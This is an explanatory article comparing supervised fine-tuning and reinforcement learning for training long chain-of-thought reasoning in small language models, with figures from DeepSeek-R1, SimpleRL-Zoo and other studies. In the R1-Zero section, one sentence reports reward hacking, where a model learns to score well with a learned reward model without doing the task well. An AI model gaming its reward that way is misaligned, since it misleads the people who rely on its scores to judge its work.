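# Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning for long chain-of-thought reasoning in small language models

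## What supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each do to a language model

Language models that solve hard problems in mathematics and programming usually write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers commonly train them to do this in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate long worked solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts problems itself, and training makes the attempts that reached a correct answer more likely. Researchers disagree about whether SFT is necessary and whether it helps or harms RL. The disagreement matters most for small models, meaning those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

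### From base model to long chain of thought

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by drawing a token from those probabilities, appending it and repeating. Pretraining fits the probabilities to a very large body of text and produces a base model.

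A base model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's textbook, Verma (2026) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. The model may still be able to answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt held no examples to follow, yet the same models solved difficult competition problems when given enough attempts.

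A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. The older, short kind goes from question to answer in a few steps, and *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes it as usually shallow and linear. A long chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens and includes checks, abandoned attempts and fresh starts. Suppose a question asks for the two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and which exceeds its own reversal by 27. A long chain of thought, in miniature, might read:

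> Try 72. The digits add up to 9. Reversed, it gives 27, and 72 − 27 = 45, which is too big. Wait, the difference is always nine times the gap between the digits, so the gap has to be 3. That gives 6 and 3. I'll check that: 63 − 36 = 27. The answer is 63.

Giving up 72 and returning to the question is backtracking. *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025) uses backtracking to formally distinguish long chains of thought from short ones, treating reasoning as a path through logical steps. A long chain may return to an earlier step, check it and take a different path from there, whereas a short chain never visits the same step twice. A similar real example appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model had squared an equation twice and reached a fourth-degree equation. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and went back to the original equation.

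### Imitating worked solutions

SFT needs pairs of a question *x* and a finished response *y*. In fine-tuning for reasoning, the response consists of a long chain of thought followed by the answer. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For one example it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

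π is the probability the model gives the example's *t*-th token, given the question and the example's earlier tokens. Training averages the loss over the whole collection. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so low-probability tokens have most of the influence on training.

Every token supplies a target, so SFT takes little compute and usually runs smoothly. In one of Verma's runs, the share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3% in 313 steps. But the formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right. A stray "hmm" in the example counts as much as a digit of the result, and the model would learn a fluent wrong solution as readily as a correct one, so whoever collects the examples has to check them beforehand.

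SFT also trains the model on text it did not write. During training, the model always predicts the next token from the preceding part of a flawless solution. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the limits of ordinary SFT. It should matter more in longer responses, since a solution of several thousand tokens gives the model many chances to reach a point that no training example covers.

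### Rewarding checked attempts

RL, as used here, replaces the worked solution with a check on the result. The model samples a complete response to a question, called a rollout. A program then compares the final answer with the known one, or for code it can run tests instead, and returns a reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The update makes the tokens of high-reward rollouts more probable and those of low-reward rollouts less probable.

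A reward of 1 means little without something to compare it with, since the question may have been easy. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward that the model should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek paper, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares several answers to the same question. With correct-or-wrong rewards, one round goes as follows:

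1. The current model writes a group of *G* rollouts for one question. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.
2. The checker gives each rollout *i* a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Every token in rollout *i* receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.
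5. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

In a group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. If two of the four had been correct, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A correct rollout therefore gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others in its group are correct. Step 4 gives every part of a rollout the same credit, so a mistake in a correct rollout gets as much credit as the sentence that later corrects it.

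GRPO has two ways to keep an update from changing the model too much. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model sampled it, and gives no further gain for pushing that ratio past a limit, commonly 20% up or down. The original version also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits that penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

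Now suppose all four rollouts fail. The rewards and their mean are all 0, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from the question, although generating the rollouts took as much computation as usual. The same happens when all four answers are correct.

How often this happens depends on where the model starts. If it solves a question once in a hundred attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain no correct one. If it succeeds one time in five, the figure is about 3%. Verma reports a first run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet attempt the task. In a later project, a model learning to use a search engine produced only malformed queries until SFT on a few hundred good examples led to some successes for RL to reinforce. These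 results come from one practitioner using models that already followed instructions, and the search task required an unfamiliar format. A base model trained on a lot of mathematics may not need SFT before RL on mathematics.

### Entropy and pass@k

GRPO learns from differences between rollouts, so it matters how varied the model's writing is. The usual measure is entropy. At a single position in the text it is

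$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a)$$

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens *a*. If two tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, the entropy is about 0.69. If one of the two has a probability of 0.99, it falls to about 0.06. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines the entropy of a model as the average of this quantity over the tokens of its responses.

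*DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. It attributes this partly to the 20% limit. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the limit, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which it can never reach. Likely tokens therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones barely change. Low entropy is fine once a model reliably produces the right answer, but if it comes early, the model may stop exploring before it finds better solutions.

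Pass@k looks at the results of variety. It is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a question is correct. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and compute, as *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) sets out,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the questions. With 2 correct answers among 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is about 77%. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, the measure shows which problems lie within the model's reach at all, and so roughly which ones RL could reinforce. The two can move in opposite directions: Yue and colleagues found that RL raised pass@1, while the untouched base models overtook the RL-trained ones once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. In mathematics, a large *k* also gives lucky guesses more room, and for that reason they read through a selection of the reasoning by hand.

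Three benchmarks recur in the experiments on training order. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong American high-school students, with 30 problems a year whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so the score from a single pass is noisy. Careful studies average over many passes, and *DAPO* used 32. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems from the larger MATH collection, most of them easier than AIME's. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

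### One's own samples and another's

The two methods are similar enough that *DeepSeekMath* describes both with one formula, in which training raises or lowers the probability of each token according to a weight. In SFT, the weight is always 1 and the text comes from outside the current model. In GRPO, the weight depends on the advantage, can be negative, and applies to text the model has just written. Researchers call learning from the current model's own samples on-policy, and learning from any other text off-policy.

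*RL's Razor* (2025) found that learning on-policy mattered more than pushing down wrong answers. It compared four training methods on a science question-answering task. GRPO and a simpler method that learns only from the model's correct answers are on-policy. SFT and SimPO learn from outside text, and SimPO also pushes down wrong answers. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the other two while changing the model significantly less, and the size of that change predicted how much of its earlier ability the model lost. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the milder forgetting under RL mainly to on-policy data. Its experiments cover several tasks and model families, but not the largest models.

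On-policy data can help with the task itself too. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers from a frozen starting model with fine-tuning it on correct answers from the model as it changed during training. The two versions did about equally well at first, but the on-policy version later did better.

RL can only reinforce behavior that appears in the model's own rollouts. If the model never backtracks, no rollout with backtracking can earn a reward. SFT can teach backtracking directly, but it may disrupt other abilities. Most arguments about the order of training depend on whether a particular model already produces behavior like this before RL begins.

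### How the order came into question

For chat assistants, SFT before RL was standard well before long reasoning became the goal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI built InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, training a reward model on human rankings of its outputs, and then using PPO to raise the reward model's score. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with small differences in data collection. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still lists fine-tuning on instructions as a prerequisite for this kind of RL, in which the reward is a learned estimate of human preferences. Once a program could check the answer, it was less obvious that a model needed demonstrations first. In January 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero,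 a reasoning model that it had trained from a base model by RL alone. DeepSeek-R1 did start with SFT, and that order became the usual one. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, call it the dominant recipe and add that the roles of SFT and RL remain to be explored.

Researchers now hold three main views. Some would always begin with a cold start, a round of SFT on long chains of thought that prepares the model for RL. Others apply RL directly to the base model and regard SFT beforehand as unnecessary or even harmful. A third group argues that a small model gains most from distillation, SFT on responses written by a stronger model, and that RL on the small model is a poor substitute.

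People usually give three reasons for fine-tuning first, all of them disputed. The first is that RL alone produces text that people find hard to read. The second is that RL requires a lot of compute for models with about 7 billion parameters or more, so fine-tuning, which requires less, should teach the model as much as it can. The third is that small models train more steadily under RL when they have been fine-tuned first.

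## The case for supervised fine-tuning first

Researchers who begin with SFT hold that RL needs existing behavior to improve. In Verma's account of the usual pipeline, the model first learns the form of a reasoned answer by imitation, and RL then improves its judgment. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), says a model must master basic reasoning skills during SFT before it can combine them during RL. *InftyThink+* (2026) goes further and says RL needs a cold start to avoid collapsing, at least in the setting it studies.

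DeepSeek, whose R1 model made this order standard, takes a milder position. *DeepSeek-R1* describes both SFT and RL as indispensable, but it justifies SFT by pointing to tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define. For reasoning, DeepSeek warns that SFT may hold a model back, because human-written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that the model needs to learn.

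### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek built R1-Zero and R1 from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. R1-Zero came first. According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, RL alone raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The first version gave 71.0% as the final figure.) But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek then trained R1 in five steps:

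1. **Cold-start data.** DeepSeek gathered thousands of reasoning questions and sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero. Filters kept those with a correct answer and a readable form, and removed repetitive or mixed-language text. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more of it, using theirs as examples. DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, tidied the reasoning, translated it into the language of the question and added a short written solution. People checked the rewritten text.
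2. **First SFT.** DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this collection for two or three passes. The result was a checkpoint called Dev1.
3. **First RL.** Dev1 practised on questions with checkable answers, with 16 rollouts per question and an extra reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
4. **Second SFT.** DeepSeek sampled new solutions from the model that had come out of the first RL stage and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on all 800,000. This produced Dev3.
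5. **Final RL.** Another 1,700 steps combined checked answers with learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which DeepSeek used only in the last 400 steps. The result was R1.

The second SFT started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 inherited none of the parameter changes from the first RL stage. Anything R1 gained from that stage came through fine-tuning on text sampled from the resulting model.

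DeepSeek describes its motive for the cold start as "primarily product-driven". Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person's first-person thoughts, whereas R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek also warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the style reflects its engineering more than any human-like intelligence.

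The paper gives scores for every stage, and some of them are shown below in percent. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench is a set of programming-contest problems.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 (first SFT) | Dev2 (first RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (final RL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
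| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |

The cold start most clearly improves instruction following. RL alone lowered the model's IF-Eval score below the 58.6 that DeepSeek-V3-Base had before any of this training, and a cold start with a few thousand examples raised it above that level.

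Dev1 is the base model after SFT on a small cold-start collection, not a fine-tuned R1-Zero, so its lower AIME score (59.0, against 77.9 for R1-Zero) does not show that SFT did damage. The base model scored 15.6 at the start of R1-Zero's training, so SFT raised its score by about 43 points. DeepSeek attributes the remaining gap to the small size of the cold-start collection. RL then raised the score to 74.0, still below R1-Zero. R1 itself finished only about two points above R1-Zero on AIME, and below it on CNMO and GPQA Diamond.

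These figures can't show whether a cold start raises or lowers what RL eventually achieves, because R1-Zero differs from R1 in more than the cold start. Its RL ran longer and had no language reward, and no second round of SFT followed. The scores also come from a very large model. DeepSeek first tried RL on base models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their responses tended to become repetitive as they grew longer.

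### When correct answers are rare

One explanation for failures like these is that a weak model succeeds too seldom for RL to learn from it. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail. If a model solves a question with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one correct answer is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{G}$$

The table applies this to groups of 16 and to a batch of 32 questions, the numbers DeepSeek used for R1.

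| Success rate per attempt | Groups with a correct answer | Questions per batch with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | about 5 |
| 10% | 81% | about 26 |

At a success rate of 0.1%, about 60% of batches would contain no correct answers, and a single question would need almost 700 rollouts for a 50% chance of at least one correct answer. If SFT raises the rate to 1%, RL gets a usable signal from about nine times as many questions for the same number of rollouts. The benefit shrinks as the model improves. Raising the success rate from 10% to 50% increases the share of questions that give a usable signal only from 81% to nearly 100%.

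This helps explain why R1-Zero could learn without SFT. If the model had a 15.6% chance of solving each AIME problem, 93% of groups would contain at least one correct answer. The true share would be lower because a model's successes cluster on the easier problems, but many groups would still contain a correct answer to learn from.

Small models can start with much lower accuracy. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on questions about financial reports and on questions that require facts from several texts. Without instructions in the prompt, the 0.6-billion-parameter model started at exactly zero accuracy, and GRPO could not begin to improve it. Even with instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model received no reward at any step of GRPO training under one version of the reward.

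However, in the same experiments, a prompt combined with a reshaped reward made GRPO much stronger for the 0.6B model without any added SFT. The calculation is a reason to raise the success rate, which can be done with SFT, easier questions, better prompts or partial credit. SFT has the advantage when the model lacks a behavior and no prompt brings it out.

SFT sometimes raises the success rate only a little. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) used it to prepare Qwen3-8B for RL on long tasks involving tools. A much larger Qwen model attempted 500 software tasks and 500 research tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the attempts that passed a check. Its success rate rose from 8.6% to 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and from 12.7% to 16.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches. This step was meant to get the model used to the tool-call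 format, and the newer Qwen3.5-9B went into RL without it. Qwen3-8B had already been through SFT and RL at Alibaba, so a base model might have gained more.

The practice also varies by subject. Yue and colleagues studied RL from the base model in mathematics, but for programming and problems with images they had to compare models that started from instruction-tuned versions. They explain that open projects in those areas usually start with an instruction-tuned model because RL from the base model is unstable and less effective.

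### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen what is already there?

SFT can help RL get started when a model rarely succeeds, but a stronger argument for SFT is that RL alone may be limited in how far it can improve a model. If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, any new way of reasoning has to come from somewhere else, and SFT is the obvious source.

The main evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who found that base models overtake their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. They tested Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the RL-trained model could. During one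 training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on AIME problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that the RL-trained model's responses were as predictable to the base model as its own more typical responses. But that test covered only two problems, with 16 responses each, so it is weak evidence that RL never produces anything new.

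Lower entropy only partly explains why the RL-trained model had a lower pass@*k* than the base model. When the researchers raised the RL-trained model's sampling entropy to match the base model's, its pass@*k* improved slightly but was still lower. Six RL algorithms gave similar results, and using 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 helped only a little.

SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had a different effect. The researchers compared a 7B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output with its base model. The fine-tuned model scored clearly higher at every *k*, and they interpret this as a sign that it learned new reasoning patterns from the teacher. This result supports SFT on text from a stronger model, but not on the kind of solutions a model already writes. The base models in the study often already wrote long, reflective reasoning in their correct answers to the hardest AIME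 problems, an observation that someone who favours RL from the base model could also cite.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning may shrink or expand the range of problems a model can solve. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which already follows instructions, on 48,000 mathematics problems. Pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics, in line with the earlier study. But on BoxNet, a puzzle that Qwen rarely solved at first, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

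They also classified the strategy used in each of 16 responses per question, for 240 questions, before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the responses after RL used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to that question. For one programming problem, every base model response compared pairs of positions directly, whereas 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search, which is faster.

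Sixteen samples are too few to tell whether this is new reasoning, because a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time has about an 85% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. Cheng and colleagues explain their results without assuming any new strategies. In their mathematical model, a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and RL changes how often it chooses each one. Suppose a base model finds a valid strategy once in 10,000 attempts. It then has about a 10% chance of solving the problem in 1,024 attempts. If RL on other problems makes that strategy a hundred times more common, the chance rises to almost 100%, even though the model has learned no new strategy. If RL instead favours strategies that don't work on the problem, the model may stop finding a solution it used to find.

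So a rise in pass@1024 doesn't refute the view that RL sharpens existing abilities, but it weakens the practical conclusion people draw from that view. A solution that appears once in 10,000 attempts is hardly available to a user, so RL that makes it common is useful. Other researchers question whether the limit is fixed. Yue and colleagues themselves left open whether larger-scale RL could surpass the base model, and Cheng and colleagues cite work in which longer training widened coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can go beyond the base model with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training questions.

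The same mathematical model suggests a drawback of starting with SFT. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions and roughly preserves their relative likelihoods, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the demonstrations. The derivation assumes training to convergence on idealised data, but the experimental results broadly agree with it. After SFT on 40,000 solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma got worse in every area outside mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base also lost ability in many areas, but it did better than the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the teacher's habits matched the student's. SFT can therefore remove ways of reasoning that RL might have used, even when it adds one that RL would be unlikely to find.

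### Cold-start data from a model that had no cold start

R1's cold-start examples came from R1-Zero, which had learned to reason by RL alone from the same base model. This weakens R1 as evidence that SFT has to come first, because RL had already produced the long reasoning that R1 learned through SFT.

The objection shows that SFT isn't necessary, at least for a base model as capable as DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it is a weaker argument against SFT being useful. Once one model has found good ways to reason, others can learn them from its text without repeating the search. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as part of the plan, with the solutions R1-Zero finds through RL helping to train other models. A team with an 8B model and a small budget can use examples from a model that someone else has already trained with RL.

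R1-Zero also started with some imitation. DeepSeek says that it added no synthetic data to the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may have picked up habits of reasoning from those answers.

Developers alternate between SFT and RL. Verma points out that R1's pipeline does this, with each stage supplying material for the next. The developers of Solar Open put successful solutions from preliminary RL runs into their SFT data. Asking which method comes first makes more sense for a single small model than for the chain of models that produced its training data.

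### What developers of open-weight models do

Recent open-weight models are still trained with SFT before RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes first training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and following instructions. Each specialist starts from the base model and undergoes SFT "to establish foundational capabilities", then GRPO. DeepSeek then merges more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This replaces the final mixed RL stage used for the company's previous model, but DeepSeek still trains the specialists with SFT before RL.

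*GLM-5* (2026) also starts with SFT, which teaches the model its ways of alternating between thinking and acting. It then uses RL for reasoning, tasks with tools and general behavior, and ends with a round of distillation that limits the loss of earlier skills.

NVIDIA fine-tunes its models on millions of examples before RL. The SFT data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include 3.7 million mathematics solutions from two DeepSeek models and about 3.5 million programming solutions from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. RL with 16 rollouts per question then improves the fine-tuned model, and distillation from specialised teachers follows. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the same start for a smaller model, with SFT followed by RL across many kinds of task. For the newer models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA began imitation before post-training, training both base models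 on 1 trillion tokens with a larger, stronger Nemotron model as teacher.

Small models are also commonly trained in this order. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models, lists the post-training stages of Apertus 1.5 8B as SFT, RL, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses) and a final alignment stage. According to Verma, Qwen3, released in 2025, had a cold start (initial SFT) on long chains of thought before its reasoning RL.

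Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in 7 and 32 billion parameter sizes. Its reasoning version goes through SFT on long reasoning, then DPO, then RL. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the developers gave the ordinary chat version the same reasoning SFT because it improved mathematics and programming without lengthening answers. This measured benefit supports SFT on long reasoning in general, but doesn't show how it affects later RL.

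The other reasons are mostly about what a finished product needs. *Solar Open Technical Report* lists following instructions, formatting responses and using the chat template alongside reasoning skills. A company that sells or releases an assistant has to teach these things whether or not they help RL, so its choice of order is weak evidence about which order produces the best reasoning. There is some experimental support for teaching basic skills first. Hu and colleagues describe work on artificial reasoning tasks in which RL generalised to new kinds of problem after SFT on separate skills, but generalised poorly after SFT on complete solutions. A cold start on long chains of thought is closer to SFT on complete solutions.

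The Olmo developers also released RL-Zero, a 7B model that skips SFT. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents it as a tool for studying how a base model's training data affect RL. The flagship model still goes through SFT before RL.

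## The case for reinforcement learning straight from the base model

The argument for skipping SFT is that demonstrations tie a model to the ways people write out their reasoning, while a model rewarded only for correct answers can find its own. The main source of this argument is DeepSeek, although it uses SFT in R1. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human examples limit how well a model that copies them can perform and keep it from exploring better ways of reasoning that people don't use. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without SFT because of this hypothesis.

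A model that skips SFT might also keep more of what it learned in pretraining, because RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3-Base to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and gave it no advice on how to reason. Each response could earn two equally weighted rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct result and a format reward for using the tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because a model in a long RL run tends to learn to score well with them without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking.

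Each batch had 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, the same size as R1's. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated more than 5 million responses. Each response could be up to 32,768 tokens long until step 8,200, and up to 65,536 after that. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy was small, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point.

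R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and reached 86.7% when the most common of several sampled answers counted as the model's answer. On the MATH collection, most of the improvement was on hard problems. Accuracy at the highest of five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while the three easiest levels reached 90% to 95% early and stayed there. Responses grew steadily longer, into the thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model reached correct answers even though its responses were hard to read.

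DeepSeek also looked for signs of reflection. Three people drew up a list of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but", and the model's use of them rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages. The word counts are weaker evidence than the scores, because longer responses contain more of most words and the jump in "wait" happened close to when the length limit was doubled.

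### Replications on smaller base models

R1-Zero's base model is far larger than most researchers can train, and DeepSeek's early attempts with small models had failed. In March 2025, three groups reported applying RL directly to smaller base models that anyone can download.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected about 129,000 problems in mathematics and reasoning, and removed those that a language model solved almost always or never. Their method was simpler than DeepSeek's. They used ordinary PPO with no penalty for drifting from the base model, and rewarded only correct answers. They didn't reward format because the base models often used the requested format anyway and soon learned to do so reliably.

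Hu and colleagues' 32B model reached 48.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by RL alone. Hu and colleagues used a tenth as many steps. However, each of their steps used 8,192 rollouts, against 512 in DeepSeek's run, so they generated more responses in total.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, tested whether reinforcement learning straight from the base model works outside the Qwen family. They applied GRPO to ten base models, with 8 rollouts per question and a reward based only on correctness. Each model trained on about 8,000 school and competition problems of a difficulty suited to it. The table gives the average score in percent over six mathematics benchmarks.

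| Base model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 5.3 | 18.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3 | 29.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6 | 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9 | 61.9 |

Every model improved, but the small models outside the Qwen family improved mostly on easy problems. About two thirds of Mistral 7B's gain came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%. On AIME 2024, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B all stayed below an average of 1% over 32 attempts. Some of the early improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Zeng and colleagues note that base models often fail to stop after answering, and RL can correct that quickly.

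The two projects share four Qwen2.5 base models, which allows a rough comparison. The scores before RL come from Zeng and colleagues.

| Qwen2.5 size | Benchmark | Before RL | Zeng and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | MATH-500 | 15.8 | 34.4 | 31.0 |
| 1.5B | MATH-500 | 29.6 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| 7B | MATH-500 | 64.6 | 78.2 | 81.4 |
| 32B | MATH-500 | 68.6 | 82.4 | 92.2 |
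| 0.5B | AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 7B | AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| 32B | AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 27.2 | 48.1 |

The larger run helped the 32B model a great deal and the two smallest models not at all. The projects also differed in algorithm, prompts, number of rollouts and data, so the cause is uncertain, but the pattern suggests that very small base models soon stop improving with more RL of this kind. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, the 0.5B and 1.5B models also scored only 12.1% and 16.8% on GPQA Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing on its four-option questions, probably because they often failed to give a usable answer.

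Research on the approach has continued at the other end of the scale, with *Ring-Zero* (2026) extending it to a trillion parameters.

### Longer responses and better reasoning

Higher scores do not show whether RL changed the way the models reason. To find out, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the responses for four behaviors: backtracking, checking a result, setting subgoals and going through cases. The results varied widely between models:

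- Mistral Small 24B went from almost no checking or backtracking to using them in about half of its responses.
- In Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Math 7B, checking and going through cases became three to four times as common.
- Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B mainly learned to set subgoals, which they did four to five times as often as before.
- Qwen2.5 7B and 32B already showed these behaviors before RL and changed little.
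- Mistral 7B showed no growth in any of them. Its longer responses turned out to be gibberish in a mixture of languages, even though its accuracy had risen.

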